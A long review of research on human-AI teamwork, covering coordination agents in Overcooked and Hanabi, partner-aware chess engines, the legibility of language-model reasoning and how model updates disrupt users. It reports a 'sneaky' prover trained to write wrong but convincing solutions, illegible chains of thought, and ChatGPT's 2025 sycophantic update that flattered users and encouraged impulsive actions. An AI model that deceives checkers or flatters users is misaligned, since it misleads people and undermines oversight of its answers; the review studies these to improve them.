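Carroll and colleagues paired people with agents trained through self-play in a simplified version of Overcooked, the cooking game that Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues later used to study leading and following. Two players try to deliver as many soups as they can before time runs out. For each soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. The five kitchen layouts posed different problems, such as a narrow space where players collide.

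The researchers recorded people playing in pairs, about 16 games per kitchen, and trained a model to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to train an agent with this model as its partner. For comparison, they trained one agent by self-play and another with a population of agents.

In simulation, agents that had practised only with other agents did extremely well when paired with agents like themselves. When paired with a model of a human player, built from recordings that no agent had trained on, they struggled to match even an agent that simply copied human play. An agent that had practised with a similar human model, built from different recordings, did much better.

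Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. Teams earned significantly more with the agent that had practised with the imitation human than with either of the others. That agent did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best alternative in the other two. In this case, teams performed worse with the partners from self-play, regardless of what people thought of those partners.

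Carroll and colleagues describe how the self-play agents failed, although they call these observations speculative. In one kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent had learned to use only the top one. It waited for its partner to deliver soup from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents usually acted as if everyone would go round in the same direction for a given part of the task. People had no preferred direction, so the agents kept bumping into them until the people gave way.

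People also learned to deal with these habits. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-play agent kept taking one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in the way, and people learned to stay out of its way. Carroll and colleagues think this is why the differences between agents were smaller with real people than in simulation, where the imitation human couldn't adapt.

Task training did not by itself make the self-play agents poor partners, because the best partner was also trained with reinforcement learning. In simulation, that partner did better than an agent trained only to imitate people. Optimising an agent for the task helped when its practice partner behaved roughly like a person. In the two kitchens where the imitation human was a poor model of real people, the advantage largely disappeared.

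Carroll and colleagues also considered whether the imitation human helped simply by exposing the agent to a wider variety of situations. They thought this unlikely, but allowed that varied enough training might recover most of the lost performance without human data. Later work supports the second point. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent to cope with several conventions and tested it in the ring-shaped kitchen. People scored higher with it than with an expert human partner, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). The convention plain self-play found worked well in only half of the situations where the choice of convention mattered. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varied both the partners and the kitchens during training and reports better coordination than earlier methods. Its study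 with people had 73 participants.

A varied set of practice partners can still leave out something that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where tomato soup takes many more steps than onion soup. Practice partners that maximise the score all learn to make onion soup, though they may follow different conventions in making it. An agent trained with such partners spoiled the plan of a person who wanted to cook tomato soup. Her plan was inefficient, but the agent wasn't much use to her because it couldn't follow it.

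### A partner that people disliked

Siu and colleagues compared two of the strongest Hanabi agents of the time. SmartBot follows hand-written rules, including common human conventions. Other-Play is a learned agent trained to avoid private conventions, so the researchers expected people to score higher with it and like it better.

Each of 29 people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The scores did not differ significantly, but people strongly preferred SmartBot. They trusted it more, said they understood it better, and rated it the better and more reliable player. Only the ratings of mental workload did not clearly favor either agent, and some players' comments suggest that Other-Play was less work because they had given up on it. One player complained that when the agent was given information, "he just throws it away".

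High scores with Other-Play didn't make players prefer it. Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. One of them had scored 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?* says that players found the learned agent unpredictable, unreliable and untrustworthy, even when the team scored well.

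The 19 players who rated themselves as experts gave Other-Play, the learned agent, much lower marks than the ten novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes harder. They also report that experience was significantly correlated with score only in SmartBot games, but the correlations (0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with Other-Play) are too close to show that experience helped less with Other-Play.

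The Hanabi result differs from what happened in Overcooked because the study shows that people disliked a partner, not that the partner lowered their score. It also doesn't show that the agents were equally good, because an experiment this small could miss a moderate difference. The study compared a learned agent with a hand-written one that already used human conventions, so it can't show what happens when a learned agent gets better.

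Other-Play may have confused people because its training assumed partners that had trained with the same goal. Human players usually agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards. Some versions also developed a private convention after all, using colour hints to tell the partner to discard the fifth card. A person might learn this by watching long enough, but the participants had only three games.

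Dislike can still affect results later. A player who has decided that hints are pointless will stop choosing them carefully, and someone at work may stop using the system. Siu and colleagues point out that experts are likely to be the first to use such systems in practice, so their opinion will affect whether anyone adopts the systems.

### What do people like in a partner?

Siu and colleagues ran a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), with 241 people to find what, other than scores, predicts which partner people prefer. They first had many publicly available Hanabi agents play with each other and measured how each one behaved. They then chose several for people to play with, including SmartBot and an agent that made random legal moves. Another used almost no conventions, so a hint about a red card meant only that the card was red.

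Some measures from games between AI agents, such as how varied an agent's actions were and how well it worked with other agents, predicted people's preference for an agent better than the score they reached with it. Developers could check these measures before any person plays. But the correlations come from a few agents in one game, so training an agent to score well on one of the measures might not make people like it.

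People can also dislike a partner for reasons unrelated to whether they can follow it. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), people and agents caught moving targets for a shared score. All five agents followed hand-written strategies, and one of them, called Ignorant, did not respond to what the person was doing. When targets were scarce, teams scored highest with Ignorant, but people chose it in only 20% of comparisons. Another agent, Omit, scored nearly as well, and people chose it 65% of the time.

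Neither the person's score nor the agent's noticeably affected which agents people preferred. People preferred agents that split the points with them about evenly. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets the person was already heading for. Yet they rated their understanding of all five agents' intentions about the same. One of the agents, Ignorant, was easy to follow but unpleasant to play with, so a low rating for a system in a study like this can't by itself show that people failed to understand it.

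Having some control over the agent seems to help. In *Controllable Complementarity* (2025), McDonald and Gonzalez trained an Overcooked agent whose habits people can set. During training, its reward was

reward = team's deliveries + w₁ × its own deliveries + w₂ × onions it put in pots + w₃ × soups it put in dishes

The three weights changed at random from game to game, and the agent could see its own, so it learned how to behave under many settings. It practised with copies of itself that had other settings, which also exposed it to many kinds of partner. A person can later set each weight to "discourage", "neutral" or "encourage". For example, someone who wants to make the deliveries herself can discourage the agent from making them.

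In a first experiment, 59 people played with this agent and with an ordinary self-play agent. The new agent was an improvement on self-play even with its controls hidden and set to neutral. In a second experiment, people found partners more effective and more enjoyable when they could set the behaviour themselves. These are people's impressions, and a partner that feels more effective doesn't necessarily raise the score. But the result suggests that letting people set a learned agent's behaviour could make it easier to predict without explaining how it works, since a person who has told the agent not to deliver soup has a fair idea of what it will do next.

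### A weaker chess engine can be the better partner

The Overcooked study did not separate an agent's skill from how well it suited its partner. Researchers can separate the two in chess, where some programs play far better than people and others imitate ordinary players.

*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) used two team versions of chess. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak partner plays it, and they can't consult each other. In "hand and brain", the strong partner names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses a move with it. The standard strong engine was a small version of Leela, which learned by self-play. The weak partner was Maia, an engine that imitates human players at around the 20th percentile on the website Lichess.

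The best move for an expert can be a poor one to leave to a beginner. Suppose a brilliant move gives the team an 80% chance of winning if the next player follows it up correctly and 20% otherwise, and the weak partner would find the follow-up 30% of the time. A simpler move gives 65% or 55%, and the weak partner would find that follow-up 90% of the time. If the strong partner always plays correctly and each has an even chance of making the team's next move, the chances of winning are

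brilliant move: 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 20) = 59%

simple move: 0.5 × 65 + 0.5 × (0.9 × 65 + 0.1 × 55) = 64.5%

An engine that assumes perfect play would choose the best move in theory. Hamade and colleagues cite grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, who said that when he plays as the brain in hand-and-brain chess, he often makes choices that are not the best in theory but suit his weaker partner.

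Researchers built three chess engines that take the partner into account. One looks a couple of moves ahead and averages over what the strong and weak players would do. Another is Maia with the added ability to search future positions. The third is Leela after further training in teams with Maia. Each engine then played with Maia against a team of Leela and another copy of Maia. Each engine's score was its share of wins, counting a draw as half.

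All three did better than Leela in both versions of the game. The look-ahead engine scored 66.5% in the tag-team games but only 14% against Leela in ordinary chess. The searching version of Maia scored about 60% in hand and brain but 0.5% against Leela one-on-one. Being weak wasn't enough to make a good partner, since plain Maia lost in the strong partner's role.

In the tag-team games, the look-ahead engine's moves lowered its team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. But its partner's moves lowered that chance by 3.37 points, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. So the engine's moves were 0.21 points worse than Leela's, while its partner's moves were 0.84 points better than those of Leela's partner.

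Part of that gain came from setting traps for the weak player on the other side, which Hamade and colleagues call "tricking". The look-ahead engine also gave its own partner immediate help, but they found none from the retrained Leela. Its win rates are therefore weaker evidence of being a good partner than they seem, especially since most jobs have no weak opponent to trick.

The engines also did worse when their partner differed from the one they were designed for, even if it was about as strong. The researchers tried the look-ahead engine with 23 models of individual Lichess players, while it still planned for a typical player of similar strength. Its median score fell to 53.3%, though it won significantly more than half in 18 of the 23 cases. When they replaced Maia with a weak version of the chess engine Stockfish, which was about as strong as Maia but very different in design, the retrained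 Leela lost.

These experiments measured results, not preferences, and every partner was a program. Hamade and colleagues say tests with human players should come next. A person might learn over time to follow up Leela's moves better, or notice what those moves are meant to set up, but Maia can do neither. The chess results do show that further training can make an engine worse at playing alone and better at playing with a weaker partner, depending on what the training rewards.

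### Correct answers that are hard to check

People who ask a language model questions often have to decide whether to accept its answers, even though they don't have to coordinate moves with it. That decision depends on legibility, which is how easily a person can follow and check a system's output. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep the model's written reasoning readable.

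In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this with grade-school maths problems. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family, rewarding it only for reaching the right answer. It became much better at the problems, but its solutions got longer, worked through each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible. Human contractors had 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was correct. They could judge solutions from before the training reliably, but they became slower and less accurate as the training went on. The decline was largest on problems the model couldn't reliably solve, where checking is most useful.

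Whether this makes the user worse off depends on how many errors get past her:

accepted errors = errors made × share of errors she misses

Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 problems wrong and its user misses 10% of those errors, so she accepts 3 wrong answers. After more training, the model gets only 10 wrong, but she now misses 40% of them and accepts 4. If the training had cut the errors to 5, with the solutions just as hard to read, she would accept only 2. Kirchner and colleagues measured how well people judged solutions, not how well people and the model performed together, so their experiment shows that legibility fell but not that team performance did.

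They also tried to prevent the loss by training a second, much smaller model, the "verifier", to predict whether a solution is correct. The larger model, the "prover", is instructed to be either helpful, writing correct solutions, or sneaky, writing wrong ones. In both roles, its solutions should convince the verifier.

In each round of training, the verifier first trains on correct and incorrect solutions from earlier rounds. Then the prover writes a batch of solutions to each problem, and the verifier scores them. A solution that scores below the batch's average earns −1. If it scores 0.5 above the average, the helpful prover earns 0.5 when it is correct and −0.5 when it is wrong, and the sneaky prover earns the opposite. Even a correct solution therefore earns the helpful prover −1 if the verifier scores it below average. The next round's verifier also trains on the latest sneaky solutions,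 which makes it harder to fool.

Over the rounds, the helpful prover solved more problems, and people became faster and more accurate at judging its solutions. By the end, people could judge its solutions as well as they could judge solutions from before training. But the prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

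The method's success depended on the size of the verifier. It worked when the verifier's initial training had used about a thousandth of the computing power used for the prover's. With a verifier ten times smaller, training became unstable. With one as large as the prover, the solutions became accurate but hard to read, perhaps because the prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Another drawback is that the sneaky role teaches a model to write errors that people find harder to spot, although Kirchner and colleagues say their test of this had design flaws.

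### Are newer models easier to read?

In the 2024 experiment, the model's working and its answer were one text. Many newer models first write a long chain of reasoning and then a separate answer for the user. Kirchner and colleagues had suggested a similar way to avoid the legibility tax, in which the model reasons in one text and shows that its answer is correct in another.

*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 models and found that some produced reasoning much harder to follow than their final answers. R1 and R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and QwQ, from Alibaba's Qwen team, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and foreign characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Anthropic's Claude models reasoned more legibly. So strong training results had made the reasoning harder to follow in some models.

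The model seemed to make some use of the illegible text in its reasoning. Its accuracy dropped heavily when it had only the legible parts, and its reasoning was less legible on harder questions. But across many attempts at the same question, *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found no real correlation between illegible reasoning and correct answers. If illegible reasoning isn't more effective, developers might be able to make the reasoning readable without losing much accuracy.

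At least some of R1's illegibility may have come from how the model was run. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the test with the same code but used a different company to host the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. A commenter there also had trouble reproducing the original result. The size of the effect in R1 is therefore uncertain, but training can produce illegible text. *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, a student project from late 2025, trained smaller models on maths and found that several training set-ups produced high accuracy but nonsensical reasoning, especially when the settings made the models' word choices more random.

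Text can also be coherent and still leave out the steps a reader needs. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, measured this by giving small language models longer and longer opening portions of a stronger model's reasoning and asking them to finish the problem each time. If the small models often reached the right answer, the reasoning had explained a lot. The study covered about 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 openly available models, on competition maths, graduate science and law-school logic questions.

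More accurate models tended to write reasoning that helped the small models slightly less (correlation −0.39). The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of the questions right but ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. But there are large exceptions, such as Kimi-K2-Thinking, which was among the most accurate models, at 70%, and wrote the most helpful reasoning of all. Across the 12 models' overall rankings for accuracy and helpfulness, the correlation is about −0.17, which could easily be chance with so few models.

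The readers in this study were small language models, and people might need different things from an explanation. Roytburg and colleagues also used only problems that all the stronger models had solved, so the results don't show how easily a reader could find a mistake in a wrong solution. In maths and logic, they found some evidence that reasoning that helped small models finish a problem was also easier for weak models to verify. This was less true for questions that depended on facts.

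The researchers left out proprietary models such as GPT-5 because the companies provide only summaries of the models' reasoning. A user who wants to check an answer has to work from the summary and the answer itself. Both may be easy to read, but the summary may leave out the step where the model went wrong.

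## What happens when a language model in daily use is changed?

People who use a language model at work learn a lot about it that nobody has written down. Someone who uses one to answer customers' emails might know that it handles refund requests well but misses sarcasm, that it keeps replies short if she asks for three sentences, and that she has to check every date. This knowledge is a mental model in Endsley's sense, covering which tasks to hand over, how to word a request and what to check afterwards.

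Several kinds of change can make that knowledge out of date. The provider can replace the model with a new version, or revise it and keep the name. It can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. It can also add tools, or a memory of what the user has told the model before. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, point out that users don't control these changes and sometimes don't know about them. The changes are also frequent. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024 and made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

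### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made an early measurement of how a model in daily use changes, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, and the results caused a long argument about what had changed. Both versions are long out of date, but the results still show how differently one update can affect different uses.

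| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Saying whether a number is prime | 84.0% correct | 51.1% correct |
| Writing code that runs exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with any extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answering research questions through a program called LangChain | 1.2% correct | 37.8% correct |
| Medical licensing exam | 86.6% correct | 82.4% correct |
| Giving an opinion when asked for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |

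Many readers took the first version of the paper, which covered fewer tasks, as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it showed a change in behaviour but no loss of ability. All 500 numbers in the original maths test were prime. When they tried 500 numbers that weren't, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so neither version was really checking whether the numbers were prime.

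Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes, and the figures in the table come from that test. But these figures don't settle the matter either. They drew the non-primes at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about two-thirds of non-primes end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" whenever the last digit was 1, 3, 7 or 9 would get all 500 primes and about 337 of the 500 non-primes right, for a score of 84%, the same as GPT-4's in March. This shortcut wouldn't have worked on Narayanan and Kapoor's non-primes, because they had left out numbers with small factors.

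The code results show the difference between ability and behaviour more clearly. The June version put formatting marks around its code, although it was told to return only code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, more of its programs were correct than in March. So the model had improved at programming, but a developer whose software ran its output directly would have seen it fail nine times in ten. The update helped LangChain users, though, because their software needed answers in a format that the March version often didn't follow.

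Narayanan and Kapoor accept that changed behaviour can hurt users as much as lost ability. Finding prompts that suit a particular task takes work, and telling frustrated users that the model could still do the task if they found a new way to ask helps them little. But some complaints about GPT-4 may have had nothing to do with updates. Willison (2023), a software developer, thought people were probably noticing more of its flaws as the novelty wore off. He also complained that OpenAI published no proper release notes, which made it hard to tell whether updates were the cause.

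### Prompts that stop working

As people use a model, they learn what they can leave out of a prompt. If it always puts a summary at the top, they have no reason to ask for one. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, tested what happens to these unstated expectations when the model changes. They collected 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They wrote prompts that each stated half of the requirements for a task, and checked how often the outputs met the stated requirements and how often they met the unstated ones.

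Yang and colleagues found that language models almost always met 41.1% of the requirements that prompts left unstated. But when they compared versions of GPT-4o and of Meta's Llama 3, 22.9% of the results got worse with the newer version. For 5.9% of unstated requirements, the rate at which models met the requirement fell by more than 20 points, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, outputs became 48% less likely to be easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for skimmable text.

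A cautious user might write down everything she wants the model to do. This helps only up to a point, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list got longer, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%. She would also have to notice which behaviors she relies on but never asked for, and she may notice one only when the model stops doing it.

More recent models show the same instability. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) ran the same two prompts on successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama models. Both prompts produce a grade from 0 to 3 for a passage's relevance to a search query, and the researchers compared these grades with ones given by people. One prompt has the model give the grade directly. The other derives the grade from the model's ratings of how well the passage answers a list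 of questions.

When GPT-5 mini replaced GPT-4o mini, the direct prompt's exact agreement with people fell from 55.8% to 35.6%, while the question-list prompt's rose from 39.0% to 45.1%. Two users making the same switch with different prompts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the new model was better. Qwen's agreement with people changed even more abruptly, going from 47.9% to 15.2% and then to 56.4% over three versions with the question-list prompt.

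For some users, the fall from 55.8% to 35.6% would matter less than it appears to. The correlation between the model's grades and people's fell only from 0.61 to 0.56, so the new version still put the passages in a similar order. It seems mainly to have changed the cutoffs between grades. A user who sorts search results by grade would notice little difference, but one who keeps only the passages graded 3 might get a very different set.

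With the direct prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had higher overall agreement than version 3.1, but it misjudged 5.7% of the cases that 3.1 had judged correctly. These new errors are called negative flips, and they are the kind of error that made Marvin's incompatible update so harmful.

A new model's low confidence might help a user spot questions that it gets wrong but the old version got right. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, examined five updates to small open models, all of which raised average accuracy. From a set of multiple-choice questions that the old version had answered correctly, they compared pairs in which the new version got one question wrong and the other right. The new version was less confident about the one it got wrong in 82% to 85% of pairs.

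Low confidence would be a useful warning of new errors if users knew which questions the old version got right, but they rarely do. When Sheng and Lu included all the questions, confidence picked out the new errors only 59% to 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Low confidence also marks questions that both versions get wrong, many of which an experienced user already knows to check. On programming tasks, comparing the two versions' probabilities for the same text often added useful information, but the best signal varied with the task and the update. Users of commercial chatbots usually can't make that comparison, because it requires access to both models' internal probabilities.

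None of these three studies observed people using the models. They measure how much of a user's knowledge an update could invalidate, but not how quickly the user would relearn it. One company's experience gives some idea of how long adapting can take. *Prompt Migration* (2025) reports that Tursio, which builds software on language models, needed a couple of months to adapt its prompts the first time it moved to a new version. It later cut this to a couple of weeks with a set of tests and a guide to the new model.

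### When the name stays the same

Developers can often avoid unexpected changes by using an identifier to request a fixed version of a model, or snapshot, while people using the chat product get whichever version the provider is running that day. Some identifiers, however, are pointers that the provider can redirect to a newer model. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 through one such identifier twice, two months apart, and found that its balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

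Using a snapshot, a fixed version of a model, should prevent such changes. Anthropic promises in the documentation for its Claude models that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. But *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), which quotes this promise, reports that a fixed Claude version behaved differently in June and August 2026. One measure of bias halved, while a related one stayed exactly the same. The model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June, but in every run in August under the setting used to recreate the June condition. The researchers think the cause is the serving layer, the software that runs the model and can affect how much it reasons. Customers have no way to keep this layer from changing.

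*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports that a dated GPT-4o snapshot gave opposite results in May and June 2026, with eight runs each time. The researchers call a silent model update the only plausible explanation, but a change in the serving layer could also explain the reversal and would affect users in the same way.

A single odd answer is much weaker evidence that a model has changed, because language models can answer the same question differently each time. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. The researchers suspect a hidden change, but ordinary randomness could also explain the failure. Telling the two apart requires repeating the question on the same day as well as on later days. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments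 of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) did this by having chatbots score political questions daily. Every model's scores differed more from one day to the next than between two runs on the same day. This comparison can't identify the cause, because the chatbots could search the web and the news was also changing.

Most people would not run such a test on the assistant that drafts their emails. They will probably notice only large changes, and may attribute smaller ones to bad luck or a badly worded request.

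Snapshots are also temporary. In 2023, OpenAI kept each one for only a few months and then required developers to switch to a newer one, as Narayanan and Kapoor noted. A developer who stays on a fixed version until it is retired avoids relearning the model with every release, but faces all the accumulated changes at once. How much notice she needs depends on how long her migration takes. Two weeks' notice would have been little use to Tursio for its first migration.

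### An update that people liked at first

In April 2025, an update trained partly on users' approval made ChatGPT a worse adviser. OpenAI released the update, a new version of GPT-4o, over a Thursday and Friday. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on the Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Someone who used ChatGPT throughout that week therefore worked with three different combinations of model and system prompt.

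In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes combined to cause the sycophancy. One was a new reward signal in training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer responses that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. It wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

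The usual tests didn't catch this. The update did well in automated evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it first seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the other results were good. OpenAI didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

A more agreeable model can be less useful even to a user who enjoys it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of her plans are good. The old model approves 90% of the good plans and 30% of the bad ones, so 75% of the plans it approves are good (0.9 / 1.2). The new model approves 98% of the good plans and 80% of the bad ones. It approves 89% of her plans instead of 60%, but only 55% of the plans it approves are good (0.98 / 1.78). If she has learned to act on the model's approval, she'll go ahead with many more bad plans,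 and she may also give the new model more thumbs-up ratings.

The episode supports part of Endsley's argument, because an update changed what the model's answers meant and OpenAI didn't tell the people who relied on them. But OpenAI judged the new version worse, so the episode doesn't show that a better system can be harder to understand. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. It also said it would let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the measurements look good.

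Memory can produce similar effects for one person at a time. A chatbot with memory uses information from earlier conversations in later ones, which saves the user from repeating herself. But if she once mentioned that she was writing for beginners, she may get simplified answers to technical questions months later and conclude that the model doesn't know the subject. A colleague who tries the same prompt may get a full answer, so they can't easily compare results. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory increases it in general.

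### Losing a tool and losing a companion

OpenAI made a more visible change in August 2025, when it released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users complained, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. It retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

The people who complained about losing GPT-4o had lost different things. Some had prompts and routines that worked with it and had to start again with a model they didn't know. Others missed GPT-4o's manner, and some had come to treat it as a friend. Bringing it back helped both groups, so its return doesn't show which loss was more common.

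Only the lost routines are relevant to whether a better model is harder to work with. Researchers could measure that loss by having experienced users do their ordinary tasks with each model and tracking how long they take to do as well with the new one as with the old. Advance notice would help these users, because they could rework their prompts before the old model disappeared. Someone attached to GPT-4o could find its replacement more accurate and entirely predictable and still miss GPT-4o. Her distress is a real downside of the change, but it isn't evidence that she failed to understand the new model.

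### Agents that revise their own plans

The changes described so far happened between conversations. An AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, can also change its approach while it works. Suppose someone asks an agent to analyse a year of sales. In the first hour, it finds that the records of returned goods are incomplete and decides to leave them out. Every later table depends on that decision, but the person who asked sees only the finished report.

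Lou and colleagues argue that this undermines an assumption in much research on teams, that partners who keep exchanging information will come to understand the task the same way. An agent often revises its plan faster than a person can follow, so its picture of the task "evolves ahead of human comprehension". Because its early decisions limit what it can do later, a small misunderstanding can grow instead of getting corrected. Each step looks reasonable given the one before, so the person may never see an obvious error that would make her stop and check.

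The argument depends on how fast the agent changes its plan and how fast its user can understand the changes. If the agent makes ten significant changes an hour and she needs ten minutes to understand each one, she can follow only six an hour and will be twelve behind after three hours. But she may not need to follow them all, because some changes cancel earlier ones and others make no difference to the result. She may also be able to check the finished work, for example by running a program's tests.

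Lou and colleagues make this argument conceptually and report no data. *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* (Lindley, Burlin and colleagues, 2026) offers a few observations from two research teams at work. In a machine-learning team of seven, members reported that using agents increased the amount of code and analysis they produced, which widened the gap between what the team had made and what any one person understood. This fits the argument, but the evidence comes from interviews and a workshop with one team. It also describes people falling behind the volume of work, which could happen with a very productive human colleague too.

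The other team, four people working with biological data, had an agent ask them questions about what they wanted, one at a time, before they started an analysis. Three of them once gave different answers to the same question and hadn't realised that they disagreed. Working through the questions together gave the team a clearer shared view of the task. But much of their discussion never reached the agent, because they typed in only the conclusions.

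Lindley and colleagues also describe working with agents from a shared store of goals, plans and meeting records. The people's aims often developed in meetings and while they worked, but the written goals, which the agents consulted first, stayed the same. The store also held transcripts of 186 meetings, so it often contained the newer thinking, but the team had trouble telling what an agent was taking into account.

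## How can developers improve a system without undoing what users have learned?

To keep an improved system familiar to its users, developers can train the new version to preserve the old one's correct answers. They can also space releases far enough apart that users benefit from what they relearn before the system changes again.

### Penalising new errors

To apply the penalty for new errors that Bansal and colleagues proposed, the developer first runs the old version on the training cases and marks the ones it gets right. She then trains the new version to minimise

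total loss = ordinary loss + λ × new-error penalty

The ordinary loss on a case is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the new version assigns to the correct answer. The new-error penalty is also −ln(p) if the old version got the case right, and zero otherwise. The developer chooses λ, the weight on compatibility.

Suppose the new version gives the correct answer a probability of 30%, so the ordinary loss is 1.2. With λ = 2, the total loss is 1.2 if the old version got the case wrong and 3.6 if it got the case right, so cases the old version got right count three times as much.

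This works only if the old version makes some mistakes on the training cases. If the developer reuses the old training data and the old version has memorised it, every case counts three times, so the result is much the same as ordinary training. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, this was rarely a problem because the old model had seen very little data.

They also tried two penalties that push the new version to copy the old one's probabilities. "Imitation" applies to every case, and "strict imitation" only to cases the old version got right. The table shows the penalties for a case the old version got right but gave the correct answer a probability of only 60%.

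| Penalty | New version also gives 60% | New version gives 95% |
|---|---|---|
| New-error | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Imitation or strict imitation | 0.67 | 1.23 |

Both kinds of imitation penalize the new version for assigning a correct answer a higher probability than the old version did. Plain imitation also passes on the old version's mistakes. If the old version gave the correct answer a probability of only 20%, the new version's penalty is 0.50 for copying that probability and 2.41 for raising it to 95%.

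The new-error penalty did best on all three of Bansal and colleagues' prediction tasks. They explain that imitation comes from distillation, a technique in which a small model copies a larger, more accurate one. Here the better model was copying the worse one, whose probabilities were also unreliable.

As λ rises, compatibility improves and performance eventually suffers. The first half of the curve is fairly flat, so a developer can make an update more compatible with little loss of performance. In the second half, more compatibility can mean a substantial loss. The flat part probably exists because many models are about equally good but make different errors, and a small penalty is enough to favor the more compatible ones. Beyond that point, the developer has to give up some improvements to keep the system right in cases it already handled correctly.

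Bansal and colleagues set Marvin's errors by hand in the assembly-line game, so they didn't test whether people do better with a model retrained this way.

### Compatible updates for larger models

For image classifiers, Yan and colleagues developed a related method called positive-congruent training. The new network is trained to match the old one's predictions, with more weight on images that the old one got right. This reduced negative flips, even though the method is close to the strict imitation that did poorly in Bansal and colleagues' tests, possibly because a large image network's predictions are more worth copying than those of Bansal and colleagues' small first models.

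Yan and colleagues reduced negative flips further by using an ensemble, several networks with combined predictions, as the reference. Later researchers also used ensembles for the new version. Ensembles help because some differences between versions come from chance in training. Suppose each newly trained network has an 80% chance of getting a certain image right. Replacing one network with another then causes a negative flip on that image 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). If five networks err independently, their majority vote is right 94% of the time, and replacing one such ensemble with another causes a negative flip only about 5.5% of the time.

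*Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the five networks' weights into a single model reduces negative flips as well as running all five, without the extra computation. It also describes a method for tasks with structured outputs, in which the old model reranks the new model's candidate answers.

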